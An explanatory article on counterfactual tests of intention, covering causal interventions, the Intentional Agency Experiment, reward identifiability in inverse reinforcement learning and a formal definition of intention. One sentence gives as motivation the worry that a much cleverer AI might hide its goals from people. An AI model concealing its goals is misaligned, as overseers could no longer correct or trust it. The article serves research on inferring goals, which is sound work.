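# Counterfactual tests of intention and agency, and the problem of holding background conditions fixed

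## What does it mean to test for an intention by asking what would have happened otherwise?

A counterfactual test of intention is a way to find out what a person, animal or machine is trying to achieve. An observer picks an outcome of the behaviour and works out whether the agent would have acted differently if the behaviour had no effect on that outcome. If so, the outcome was probably one of the agent's aims. Versions of this test appear in the philosophy of action, computer science, and experiments with animals and infants.

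We need a counterfactual test because regularly reaching an outcome is not what makes it a goal. A rock that comes loose on a hillside rolls to the bottom, and an ant near some spilt sugar walks to the sugar. Both end up in the same place time after time, from many starting points. Most people would say the ant is after the sugar and the rock is after nothing. But a sceptic can describe the rock as seeking low ground, or as trying to minimise its gravitational energy, and we cannot refute that description just by recording where rocks and ants end up.

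People distinguish the ant from the rock by what each would have done in other circumstances. They suppose that the ant goes left because the left path leads to sugar, and that it would go elsewhere if the sugar were elsewhere, while the rock would roll the same way whatever lay at the bottom. Philosophers make roughly the same distinction. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, ants building a nest act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not.

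A goal is an outcome that something acts to bring about. An intention is the aim with which an agent acts, as distinct from effects that the agent merely foresees. Agency is the capacity to choose actions for their effects, and some of the tests treat it as a matter of degree, so that an ant can have a little and a human much more. A side effect is an effect of an action that was not part of the reason for it, even if the agent foresaw it. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024), a paper that defines intention for AI systems, gives the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Bob intends to collect the money, and the loss of the car is a side effect even though he knew it would happen.

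### Three things that go by the name of intention

These tests cannot identify everything the word "intention" covers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) distinguishes three uses: intention for the future, as when someone intends to write a book review but has yet to open the book; the intention with which someone acts, as when a person types in order to produce an introductory sentence; and intentional action, which is doing something intentionally.

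These differ in ways that matter for testing. The would-be reviewer has done nothing yet, so there is no action whose purpose an observer could test. The difference between the other two is less obvious, but a case adapted from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe shows it. A man whose job is to pump water into a house's cistern discovers that the water is poisonous and keeps pumping. He poisons the people in the house intentionally, although he neither wants nor intends to harm them. A counterfactual test would class the poisoning as a side effect, because he would also have pumped if the water had been clean.

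A finding of "not intended" therefore does not clear an agent of blame. Lawyers separately recognize indirect intent, which covers the almost certain side effects of what someone directly intends, and Ward and colleagues state that their definition captures only direct intent. They also consider only the intention with which an agent acts, which they tie to the agent's reasons for choosing one action over another. Anscombe doubted that the word "intention" is simply ambiguous between its three uses, and how those uses are related remains the main question in the philosophy of intention, which the tests do not answer.

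Donald Davidson argued that animals cannot act for reasons, because acting for a reason requires beliefs, having beliefs requires the concept of belief, and animals lack that concept. Helen Steward replies that children recognise agents before they can attribute beliefs to anyone, which points to a less demanding kind of agency that animals could share. This kind is enough for the ant example, since it requires only that the ant's movements depend on what they bring about.

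### Which reason was the real one?

Davidson also left a puzzle that explains why counterfactuals are attractive here. Suppose Larry goes to Gus the barber. He wants a haircut and a bottle of cream soda, which he believes Gus sells. Either wish would make sense of the trip, but he goes only for the haircut. Davidson held that the haircut is the real reason because the wish for it caused the trip and the wish for soda did not.

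Some of Davidson's opponents answer him with counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on action describes an example from Guido Löhrer and Scott Sehon, in which Mary eats asparagus that is both delicious and healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it weren't delicious, but not if it were unhealthy, then she ate it for her health. Löhrer and Sehon do not think these counterfactuals depend on causes in Mary's mind, though Davidson's followers presumably would. An observer can use the counterfactuals without settling that dispute.

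A counterfactual is a statement about what would have happened had something been different. It is easy to confuse with an ordinary "if" sentence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) contrasts the well-known pair "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" and "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would've." Anyone who knows that Kennedy was assassinated should accept the first, but the second is true only if something like a backup assassin was waiting. A speaker who says the first keeps the known outcome and revises a guess about who was responsible, while a speaker who says the second imagines a change and follows its consequences. Tests of intention need the second kind of sentence. "If the left path hadn't led to the sugar, the ant would have taken another" is a claim about what the ant was doing, whereas "If the ant didn't get to the sugar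 by the left path, it got there by another" only infers the ant's route from the fact that it arrived.

### A causal model of the ant

Following the consequences of an imagined change takes some rule for what else changes along with it. Causal models supply one. A causal model is a set of variables with equations stating how each depends on the others. For the ant, three variables are enough: the route it takes, *A* (left or right); whether it arrives at the sugar, *G* (1 if yes, 0 if no); and whether it eats any, *E* (again 1 or 0). The equations have this form:

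- *A* = *f*(*U*₁)
- *G* = *g*(*A*, *U*₂)
- *E* = *h*(*G*, *U*₃)

The *U* terms stand for everything that affects a variable but has no variable of its own, such as the weather or the ant's appetite. Every causal model also assumes some background conditions that get no symbol at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) describes a model of a gas grill that omits oxygen because the modeller assumes there is enough to sustain a flame.

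An intervention sets a variable, or replaces its equation, from outside the model. Setting the ant's route to the left, written do(*A* = left), means replacing the first equation with *A* = left and keeping the other two. An intervention can affect only variables later in the causal order. Putting the ant on the left path can change whether it arrives and whether it eats. Carrying it to the sugar, do(*G* = 1), can change whether it eats, but gives no evidence about the route it would have chosen.

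This is why watching an action and setting it can give different answers. The probability of arrival among ants that someone sees going left is P(*G* = 1 | *A* = left). The probability of arrival if someone puts ants on the left path is P(*G* = 1 | do(*A* = left)). If nothing outside the model influenced both route and arrival, the two would be equal. But suppose that the weather influences both. Half of all days are dry. On dry days nine ants in ten go left, and on wet days only one in ten does. The left path gets an ant to the sugar with probability 0.9 in dry weather and 0.3 in wet; for the right path the figures are 0.7 and 0.1. (The numbers are invented.)

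Of the ants that go left of their own accord, 90% are out on a dry day, so their chance of arriving is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.84. Ants that an experimenter puts on the left path, whatever the weather, have a dry day only half the time, and their chance is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60. The same sums for the right path complete the picture:

| Route | Chance of arrival when someone observes the route | Chance of arrival when someone sets the route |
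| --- | --- | --- |
| Left | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| Right | 0.16 | 0.40 |

To a passive observer the left path looks better by 68 percentage points. Its real advantage is 20 points, and the rest is weather.

The right-hand column is the relevant one for judging intentions, because the reason to choose an action as a means is what it brings about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on causal models gives a human example with the same structure. Cheryl sometimes has a potassium deficiency, unknown to her, that causes her both to eat bananas and to get migraines. Given that she eats a banana, the probability of a migraine is about 0.65. If an intervention makes her eat one, the probability is 0.26, the same as if she abstained, because bananas do her no harm. An observer who relied on the first figure would wrongly think that Cheryl was risking a migraine by eating the banana.

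Real interventions can fail in ways that the notation doesn't show. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes the ideal intervention as a "surgical" change and gives four conditions for it, due to James Woodward and Christopher Hitchcock. Suppose an experimenter moves ants onto the left path with tweezers. She alone must determine the route, overriding whatever usually does. The tweezers must not affect arrival in any other way, such as by injuring a leg. Her decision to move an ant must not depend on anything that separately affects arrival, such as dry weather. She must also leave the other causes of arrival unchanged. Medical trials have the same problem when patients recover because a doctor gave them a pill, even though the pill itself does nothing.

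### Blocking the goal and guaranteeing it

A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation it may observe. For example, "left when dry, right when wet" is a policy for the ant. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects on the world. To test for an intention, the experimenter changes just one of these effects, how *G* depends on *A*, and then sees which route the ant adopts.

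In a blocking test, the experimenter prevents an action from achieving the goal and checks whether the system switches to another. For the ant, the new equation gives *G* = 0 whenever *A* = left, so the left path can no longer lead to sugar. The right path still has a 0.40 chance, so an ant that was going left for the sugar should switch to the right. The Intentional Agency Experiment, a formal version of this test, repeats the blocking with one action after another.

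In a guarantee test, the experimenter makes an outcome certain whatever the system does, then checks whether the system stops acting to bring it about. The equation for the outcome becomes *G* = 1 for every route. Ward and colleagues give the example of Alice, who waters her plants to make them grow. If the plants were certain to grow anyway, she would no longer want to water them, so her intention in watering them is to make them grow. Similarly, an ant that went left only for the sugar would have no reason to go left if the sugar were guaranteed.

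Both tests cut the dependence of the goal on the action, one by making the goal fail and the other by making it certain. To see what they can pick out, compare the sugar-seeking ant with one that goes left because the left path is shady and reaches the sugar by the way:

| Change | Ant going left for the sugar | Ant going left for the shade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The left path no longer leads to sugar | Switches to the right | Keeps left |
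| Every route leads to sugar | Has no further reason to go left | Keeps left |

The two tests have different limitations. Blocking works only if the ant has another way to reach the sugar. If there is only one path, an ant that wants sugar and an ant that wants shade might both stay on it. The guarantee doesn't require a second path to the sugar, but its result is less conclusive. An ant with no further reason to go left may still keep walking if walking has no downside, and an observer could mistake its indifference for a desire for shade.

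A further complication in how the tests use the model is that altering the equation for *G* cannot by itself alter *A*, because *A* comes earlier and effects run forwards. The route changes only if the ant registers that the paths now lead elsewhere, whether by smell, by trial and error or, for a human being, by being told. Whatever provides that information may also provide other information.

Both tests rely on the condition ceteris paribus, "other things equal", a term familiar from economics meaning that all factors except the one under study are unchanged or absent. Without this condition, an ant that changes course may be reacting to something else that changed along with the path, such as a strange smell, and an ant that keeps its course may have found a new reason for doing so.

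## How does the Intentional Agency Experiment define intention?

Blocking one route shows at most that an ant will switch once, so the Intentional Agency Experiment repeats the blocking and measures how long the agent's choices keep matching the goal. Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel proposed it in a blog post on 10 July 2018. According to *AI Alignment Writing Day 2018* (Pace, 2019), attendees of a summer programme of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation in Berkeley, had that whole day to write up their ideas and produced 28 posts. The post was written quickly, so the definition is short, and the first commenters focused on the several things it leaves open.

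Gietelink Oldenziel defines an agent's intention towards a particular goal as a pattern of counterfactuals: what the agent would do if its first choice could not reach the goal, what it would do if its second choice could not either, and so on. The post was motivated by the worry that a machine much cleverer than people might hide its goals, but he sets that case aside and imagines a small, cooperative robot.

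### The procedure

The world, *W*, is a causal model like the one for the ant, with variables *N*₀ to *N*ₖ. The agent, *R*, has a list of possible actions, *a*₁ to *a*ₙ. Its supposed goal, *G*, is for one of the variables to take a certain value, such as *N*₀ = 10.

1. The tester works out which action is best for *G*. This is the action *b* for which P(*G* | do(*b*)) ≥ P(*G* | do(*a*ᵢ)) for every *i* from 1 to *n*.
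2. *R* chooses an action. If it chooses anything other than *b*, the test stops, and the verdict is that *R* does not have the goal *G*.
3. If *R* chooses *b*, the tester calls that choice *A*₁, tells *R* that P(*G* | *A*₁) = 0, and offers it the option of changing its action.
4. One of the remaining actions is now the best for *G*. If *R* chooses it, that choice is *A*₂, and the tester adds that P(*G* | *A*₂) = 0. The test goes on like this until *R* chooses wrongly or runs out of actions.

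*R* counts as having more agency with every round it passes. Gietelink Oldenziel imagines a scale with a rock at the bottom, because it has no possible actions, followed by an ant, which might pass some rounds, and then human beings.

Because *A*₁ is something the agent does, P(*G* | *A*₁) = 0 describes an intervention and is short for P(*G* | do(*b*)) = 0. The equation is false, since the best action normally works, but *R* has to choose as if it were true while keeping all its other beliefs. Gietelink Oldenziel means this strictly, and pictures an omnipotent being that lets the action happen and prevents *G* at the last possible moment.

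### Four corridors

Suppose that the robot is in a building with a charging point, and that *N*₀ is its battery level, with 10 meaning full. It can take one of four corridors, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which lead to a full battery with probabilities 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 (these numbers are invented). A robot that wants a full battery takes *a*₁. When the tester tells it that *a*₁ will not lead to a full battery, it takes *a*₂, and when the tester rules out *a*₂ as well, it takes *a*₃. In the fourth round only *a*₄ is left, so it has nothing to decide.

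A second robot has the goal of delivering a letter. The corridors have success rates of 0.8, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 for this goal, so the robot ranks them *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₄, *a*₃. A third robot picks a corridor at random.

| Round | Corridors left | Charging robot | Letter robot | Chance that the random robot has passed so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄ | *a*₁ | *a*₁ | 1/4 |
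| 2 | *a*₂, *a*₃, *a*₄ | *a*₂ | *a*₂ | 1/12 |
| 3 | *a*₃, *a*₄ | *a*₃ | *a*₄ (fails) | 1/24 |
| 4 | *a*₄ | *a*₄ | | 1/24 |

The letter robot passes the first two rounds but fails the third. The random robot passes every round with probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, or about 4%. With *n* actions its chance is 1/*n*!, so with ten corridors it would be less than one in three million.

The table assumes that the tester withdraws each corridor once the robot has chosen it, which fits the instruction to find the next best among the *remaining* actions. But *R* also gets the *option* of changing its action, which it can presumably decline. This matters a lot for the letter robot, which has no interest in the battery. When told that *a*₁ no longer leads to a full battery, it stays with *a*₁, which still gets the letter delivered four times in five, and it fails in the second round. A random robot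 that can repeat itself passes with probability 1/4 × 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/64. Allowing repeats makes the test closer to the blocking test for the ant, in which the ant that wanted shade kept left. It also makes the test better, because it checks whether the agent cares that *G* in particular has failed.

### What a full pass recovers

If the tester withdraws the corridors, a complete run gives only the order in which the robot ranks them. Four actions have 24 possible orders. Passing the first round leaves six, passing the second leaves two, and passing the third leaves one.

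Any number of goals can share that order. If a robot wants to reach the kitchen, and the corridors get it there with probabilities 0.51, 0.50, 0.02 and 0.01, it makes the same choices as the charging robot, so it passes every round of a test for wanting a full battery. Every order is right for some goal, so a tester who picked the goal after watching could give even the random robot a perfect score. The figure of 1/24 holds only if the tester names *G* in advance.

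Leaving the blocked corridors open exposes the kitchen robot, which would stay with *a*₁, but not a robot that wants to charge so that it can work the evening shift. Suppose this robot completes the shift half the time with a full battery and never without one. Its chances of completing the shift are then 0.45, 0.30, 0.15 and 0, and whatever stops it from charging also stops it from working. It therefore behaves like the charging robot in every round of either version. The verdict that it intends to charge is correct, since it intends charging as a means, but the tester has not found out what the charging is for.

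This kind of problem is well known in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's goals from its behaviour. Researchers in the field describe a goal by a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing that can happen, and assume that the agent tries to maximise its total reward. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) states that several reward functions typically fit the same data, even when the data are unlimited.

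How much an observer can recover depends on the kind of choice the agent faces. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked this out for several sources of data. An agent that always picks the better of two options reveals only which one is better, never by how much. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more. In a common model, Boltzmann noise, an agent that values two options at *u*₁ and *u*₂ picks the first with probability

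e^(β*u*₁) / (e^(β*u*₁) + e^(β*u*₂)),

where β measures how reliable the agent is. With β = 5, the charging robot would choose *a*₁ over *a*₂ about 82% of the time, and the kitchen robot only 51% of the time, because for the kitchen robot the two corridors are almost equally good. So a tester can learn more from a fallible robot than from a flawless one. As Skalse and colleagues stress, though, this depends heavily on the mistakes having exactly this form and on seeing each choice an unlimited number of times. The Intentional Agency Experiment stops at the first mistake.

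An experimenter can also measure the gaps with gambles. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes a procedure for an experimenter who can redesign the agent's surroundings at will. The experimenter first finds the states that the agent likes best and least by having it choose between pairs of states. Then, for each other state, the agent chooses between staying there for certain and a gamble between the best and worst states, and the experimenter adjusts the odds until the agent is indifferent.

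The same method distinguishes the charging robot from the kitchen robot. The charging robot is indifferent between *a*₂ and a gamble that sends it down *a*₁ with probability 2/3 and down *a*₄ otherwise, since 2/3 × 0.9 = 0.6. For the kitchen robot, the probability of *a*₁ must be 0.98. The evening-shift robot is also indifferent at 2/3, because all its chances are half the charging robot's and the halving cancels out.

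Amin and Singh also show why observing an agent in a single environment is seldom enough to determine what it values. If an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square *x*, it may find only *x* rewarding. It may also find square *y* rewarding, but less so, and pass through it whenever it lies on a shortest path to *x*. The experimenter can distinguish these explanations by moving the walls. If the agent goes to *y* instead of *x* when *x* is at least 11 steps away and *y* is at most four, then it values *y*, and the experimenter learns something about how much.

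In simulations on 10 × 10 grids, where one square had a reward of 10 and five others had a reward of 1, the best method restricted to a single maze still gave an estimate that was off by more than 5 for at least one square. Even unlimited experiments can't determine the scale of the rewards, which is arbitrary, much as prices can be in dollars or cents. Nor can they rule out that the agent is indifferent to everything, since all actions are equally good to an indifferent agent and it could therefore behave in any way.

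These recoveries all depend on knowing how the agent turns its wants into choices. Amin and Singh assume that it chooses optimally. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) assume a particular kind of randomness in its choices, and show that behaviour in two sufficiently different environments then determines the reward function up to a constant.

### Robots that choose badly

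Gietelink Oldenziel expects agents to sometimes miss the best action because they lack computing power or don't know everything about *W*. He suggests letting the test continue when *R*'s choice is close to the best one, and adding a parameter for how long *R* has to think.

The first allowance weakens the test. Suppose that a robot passes a round if its corridor is no more than 0.3 worse than the best one still available, and that the tester withdraws corridors as before. Five of the 24 orders now pass, so the random robot passes about one time in five. Worse, the five include *a*₁, *a*₂, *a*₄, *a*₃, so the letter robot passes too. An allowance for a clumsy robot's small errors also lets a competent robot with a slightly different goal pass.

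Thinking time doesn't have this drawback, because it helps the robot without lowering the standard. But it doesn't help a robot with a wrong map. If the robot believes that *a*₂ is the surest way to the charging point, it takes *a*₂ in the first round, and the tester concludes that it does not want a full battery. The same happens if the robot knows something the tester doesn't, such as that a door along *a*₁ is locked. In both cases the tester should rank the corridors by the robot's own estimates. But then the tester has to infer both what the robot believes and what it wants from the same three choices.

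### Where does the list of actions come from?

The procedure doesn't explain how a tester knows that a robot has four actions and a rock has none. One early commenter gave the example of a rock in a bowl, which ends up at the bottom wherever someone lets go of it. The rock can't want to get there as fast as possible, because it doesn't rush to the bottom and stop. But the commenter suggested that it might have a more complicated goal, and that the complexity shouldn't count against it.

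The experiment excludes the rock only by giving it an empty list of actions, and an observer can't tell from watching the rock that the list should be empty. A rock that could either float or roll, and chooses to roll, looks just like a rock that can only roll. The commenter thinks people settle the matter by using some knowledge of physics, since they see nothing on the rock that could make it float.

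Gietelink Oldenziel replied that actions exist only relative to a coarse-grained model, one that leaves out most of the physical detail. In a fully deterministic description of the world, human beings have no actions either. He means *potential* actions, the answers an agent would give if someone asked it to consider hypothetical situations. A rock balanced on a mountain peak could fall either way, but it has no actions in this sense because nobody can ask it to consider hypothetical situations.

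Gietelink Oldenziel admits that nobody can ask an ant either, so only a human being or a sophisticated robot could take the test as he defines it, although his original scale had the ant passing some of the rounds. The commenter thought that the ant should count for something, because it has sensors. An experimenter can vary what it senses and see whether it behaves differently, which is impossible with a rock. A thermostat is an awkward case in between. Unlike a rock, it responds to temperature, but it never considers a hypothetical situation, so on Gietelink Oldenziel's account it has no actions.

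The commenter has the stronger argument. A tester can't use the experiment to discover that a rock lacks agency, because the tester has already decided that by leaving the list empty. The lowest point on the scale is therefore an assumption, but this isn't a reason to abandon the experiment, since every causal model starts from a choice of variables.

The version in which the blocked action stays available would have been a better reply to Gietelink Oldenziel. If the tester assumes that the rock can either roll or float down, and that its goal is to reach the bottom of the bowl, the rock passes the first round by rolling. The tester then puts a ledge halfway down. A rock that wanted to reach the bottom and could float would now float. A real rock rolls onto the ledge and stays there, so it fails, and the tester doesn't need to know whether it could have floated.

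This is close to Kenton and colleagues' idea that an agent is something that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. But an ant with only one path to the sugar would also fail the test, however hungry it was.

The length of the list also affects the score. A robot with two corridors can pass only one round that involves a choice, no matter how much it wants to charge, and a robot choosing at random would pass that round half the time. The number of rounds passed is therefore a poor way to compare the agency of a robot with two options to that of a robot with ten.

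### Does a choice show a goal at all?

Another commenter objected to the second step, which infers that *R* doesn't have the goal if it doesn't choose the best action. This inference needs an assumption connecting *R*'s choices to its goals. That assumption is probably a fact about how *R* works, which is what the tester is trying to find out. The commenter suspected that a general impossibility result applied here, and cited a related one from Armstrong and Mindermann's *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

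Most work in inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people act optimally apart from random mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann drop that assumption because people also make systematic mistakes. They divide an agent into a reward function *r* and a planner *p*. The planner takes a reward function and produces a policy π, so that *p*(*r*) = π, and an observer sees only the policy. The planner contains all of the agent's skill, forgetfulness and bias.

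Their first theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner leads from one to the other. The proof takes one line: choose the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Behaviour alone therefore puts no limit on what the agent might want. The charging robot, for example, fits all of these descriptions:

| How the robot chooses | What it wants |
| --- | --- |
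| Takes the corridor most likely to get it what it wants | A full battery |
| Takes the corridor least likely to get it what it wants | A battery that is not full |
| Works through the corridors in a fixed order | Nothing |
| Takes whichever corridor it likes best at the time | To take *a*₁ first, then *a*₂, then *a*₃, then *a*₄ |

Adding rounds or corridors would not shorten the table, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the entire policy. Changing the maze works for Amin and Singh only because they assume that the agent is optimal.

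Choosing the simplest explanation isn't enough to identify what an agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. They show that in any reasonable programming language, explanations like the last two in the table are among the shortest that fit, because a program for the policy needs only a small addition to become either of them. The explanation with everything reversed adds only two minus signs to the original, so we can't even use simplicity to tell whether an agent wants something or its opposite.

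The paper's title depends on a further claim, that the correct account of a person's goals and failings is more complicated than these degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but don't prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, with a stronger effect for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to get all such effects right, for everyone. The claim is plausible, but the reversed explanation is a problem even if the claim is false. Someone trying to serve an agent like this has no safe guess, because for any course of action, some reward function makes it at least half as bad as the worst available one.

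Gietelink Oldenziel answered that the link between choice and goal is part of the model. He is *defining* intention, so a reader may dislike the definition but cannot accept it and still reject the conclusion. He also doubted that anyone would find a general impossibility result, since people can recognise agency, and he compared his critics to someone who objects to Galileo's results because of air resistance.

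He is right that a theorem about inference can't refute a definition. The comparison with Galileo is weaker. A physicist can measure air resistance and correct for it, but by the theorem, no further observation of behaviour will reveal the planner. People's success in reading each other isn't evidence against the theorem. Armstrong and Mindermann raise that point and conclude that people must share assumptions, not learned from observation, about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They call these normative assumptions.

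The Intentional Agency Experiment assumes that *R* picks the best available action for whatever it wants. Economists make much the same assumption when they infer preferences from purchases. Armstrong and Mindermann consider it an acceptable approximation in many cases, but warn that someone can fail to reach an achievable goal without having wanted to fail. The second step of the experiment does not account for this possibility.

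Assuming that the robot is rational excludes only the second row of the table, where the robot defeats its own purposes. The third row remains because a robot that wants nothing cannot choose badly, and the fourth remains because liking certain corridors in a certain order is not irrational. To exclude those rows, a tester must also assume that the robot wants something, and that it wants a state of the world rather than a sequence of moves. Both assumptions are reasonable for a robot with a low battery, but the commenter was right that the definition should have stated them.

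Another way around the problem is to look at how the agent reaches its decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a game of poker between Alice and Bob. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two missing tens. The odds are against that, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. Either she wants the money and trusts the odds, or she wants Bob, trusts her reading of his confidence, and hopes to flatter him with a big win. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this situation, yet both lead her to call.

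Alice's algorithm would show the difference. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Reading an algorithm this way requires being confident that its variables mean what their names suggest, and the variables in a human brain have no names. A friend of Alice's could probably find out more easily by watching what she does when she knows Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that this would work, but only because the friend would already be making many normative assumptions about Alice.

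## How can fixing an outcome separate what was intended from a side effect?

Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem applies to an observer who knows only the agent's behaviour. An observer who also knows the agent's beliefs and values, and assumes that it chooses whatever it expects to be best, does not need to run a guarantee test. The observer can calculate whether the agent would still have had a reason to act if the outcome had been guaranteed.

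*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) turned this calculation into a definition. It describes an agent by the probabilities the agent gives to different causal models and background conditions, and by a utility function, which assigns a number to every complete way the world could turn out. An action's expected utility is the average of those numbers, weighted by the probabilities, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected utility.

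They begin with the simple counterfactual test, which takes one outcome at a time. A murder plot shows why it is not enough.

### Louis plants a bomb

Louis's cousin Rufus stands between him and an inheritance. Louis plants a bomb at the table where Rufus is about to have lunch with Sibella. Rufus's death is worth 100 units of utility to Louis, Sibella's is worth 0, and going to prison is worth −200. Suppose planting the bomb carries a one in ten chance of prison (an invented figure). Then planting it is worth 100 − 20 = 80, and not planting it is worth 0.

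If Rufus were certain to die anyway, not planting the bomb would be worth 100, so Louis would stay at home. If only Sibella were certain to die anyway, not planting it would still be worth 0, so Louis would plant it. He therefore intends Rufus's death, and Sibella's is a side effect.

Now suppose Louis wants both Rufus and Sibella dead and values each death at 50. Planting the bomb is still worth 80. If Rufus is about to die of a heart attack, not planting it is worth 50, so Louis plants it to kill Sibella. If Sibella is about to die instead, he plants it to kill Rufus. The simple test therefore implies that he intends neither death, although the two deaths are his only reasons for acting.

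Blocking the outcome does no better. If Rufus is wearing a bomb-proof vest, the bomb is worth 50 − 20 = 30, which is still above zero. When utilities add up like this, blocking an outcome and guaranteeing it always give the same result, because each removes the same 50 units from the advantage of acting.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner solve the problem by fixing outcomes in groups:

| Deaths that are certain anyway | Value of not planting the bomb if Louis cares only about Rufus | Value of not planting the bomb if Louis wants both dead |
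| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus's | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella's | 0 | 50 |
| Both | 100 | 100 |

Louis loses his reason to act wherever the figure reaches 80. If he wants both dead, it reaches 80 only when both deaths are certain, so the definition counts both as outcomes he intends to affect. Without a further condition, Sibella's death would also count as intended when Louis cares only about Rufus, because making both deaths certain still removes his reason to act. The group of outcomes made certain must therefore be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would be enough. In this case, making Rufus's death certain is enough, so Sibella's death doesn't count as intended.

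To state this generally, let *a* be the chosen action and *O* a set of outcome variables. The reference set, REF(*a*), contains the alternative actions with which we compare *a*. Write EU(*a*) for the expected utility of *a*, and EU(*a*′; *O*′ as under *a*) for the expected utility of an alternative *a*′ when an intervention gives the variables in *O*′ the values they would have had under *a*. The agent intends to affect *O* by doing *a* if some set *O*′ that includes *O* meets two conditions:

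- EU(*a*) ≤ EU(*a*′; *O*′ as under *a*) for the best *a*′ in REF(*a*);
- for every smaller set *O*″ within *O*′, EU(*a*) > EU(*a*′; *O*″ as under *a*) for every *a*′ in REF(*a*).

If we fix everything in *O*′ to turn out as it would have under *a*, some alternative becomes at least as good as *a*, but this stops being true if we leave anything out of *O*′. When the results of *a* depend on chance, the intervention sets *O*′ to whatever *a* would have produced in each possible case. If Louis thinks that the bomb might be a dud, then Rufus survives in the cases where it would have been one.

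The "≤" in the first condition covers the indifferent ant, which may keep going left once the sugar is guaranteed. The definition only requires another action to become at least as good, so a tie is sufficient.

The smaller sets in the second condition include the empty set, so *a* must be strictly better than the alternatives when nothing is fixed. Someone who is indifferent between acting and not acting therefore intends nothing by acting.

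### Instead of what?

The obvious reference set is everything else the agent could have done, which Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues used in an earlier definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show that this gives a strange result for a philanthropist named Daniel, who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1. Programme 1 supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, programme 2 supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, and each has an overhead of 1. Programme 1 is therefore worth 8, programme 2 6, and doing nothing 0, so Daniel chooses programme 1.

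| What Daniel gets in any case | Value of programme 2 | Value of doing nothing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 2 + 5 − 1 = 6 | 0 |
| 5 schools | 5 + 5 − 1 = 9 | 5 |
| 4 clinics | 2 + 4 − 1 = 5 | 4 |
| 5 schools and 4 clinics | 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 | 9 |

An alternative is at least as good as programme 1 if its value is at least 8. Suppose the reference set contains both programme 2 and doing nothing. Fixing the schools is then enough by itself, because Daniel would switch to programme 2 if he already had five schools. Fixing only the clinics is not enough, and fixing both doesn't count because the pair isn't minimal. By this test, Daniel intends to support only schools, although he cares just as much about clinics and is paying for four of them. If the reference set contains only doing nothing, fixing either outcome alone is not enough but fixing both is, so he intends to support both.

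Both verdicts make sense because they answer different questions. Daniel chose programme 1 over programme 2 because of the schools, since programme 2 would have supported more clinics. He chose programme 1 over doing nothing because of both the schools and the clinics. The question of what he intended therefore has no complete answer until we specify the alternative.

The same thing happens when a man takes a job that pays $1,000 and impresses his girlfriend. If the alternative was unemployment, he intends both to earn the money and to impress her. If everyone expected him to take another job with the same pay, which would have pleased his parents, he intends only to impress his girlfriend, because he would have had the money either way.

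Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner recommend comparing an action with a natural default, such as doing nothing, and sometimes also with what society regards as the moral choice. In their example, a man can save George, or he can save both Tom and Jim but ruin his new shoes. He values each life at 10 and the shoes at 10.5, and he subtracts 1 for the trouble of either rescue. Saving George is therefore worth 9 and saving the other two is worth 8.5, so he saves George. He intends only to save George if the comparison is with doing nothing, but he also intends to spare his shoes if it is with saving Tom and Jim, since saving them without ruining the shoes would have been worth 19, more than saving George.

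Most people would want the definition to take the shoes into account. But if an action belongs in the reference set because it is the moral one, the observer's moral views help determine what the agent intended, which is awkward if the finding will then be used to judge him. A more neutral reason to include the action is that he came very close to choosing it, but the same reasoning would put programme 2 back into Daniel's reference set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that intentions depend on the model and that people may disagree about which model is right.

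### Which outcome, and in which circumstances?

Intending to affect something is different from intending a particular result. A doctor removes part of a patient's lung because nothing else could cure the cancer, and the patient dies in the operation. The doctor intended to affect whether the patient lived, but did not intend the death.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore add a definition. An agent intends to *bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect the variable, considers that value possible given the action, and expects no other possible value to be better. Under this definition, the doctor intends a cure. They admit that "intends" fits badly when the odds are poor. Someone who buys a lottery ticket hopes, rather than intends, to win $5 million, and would also be happy with a smaller prize.

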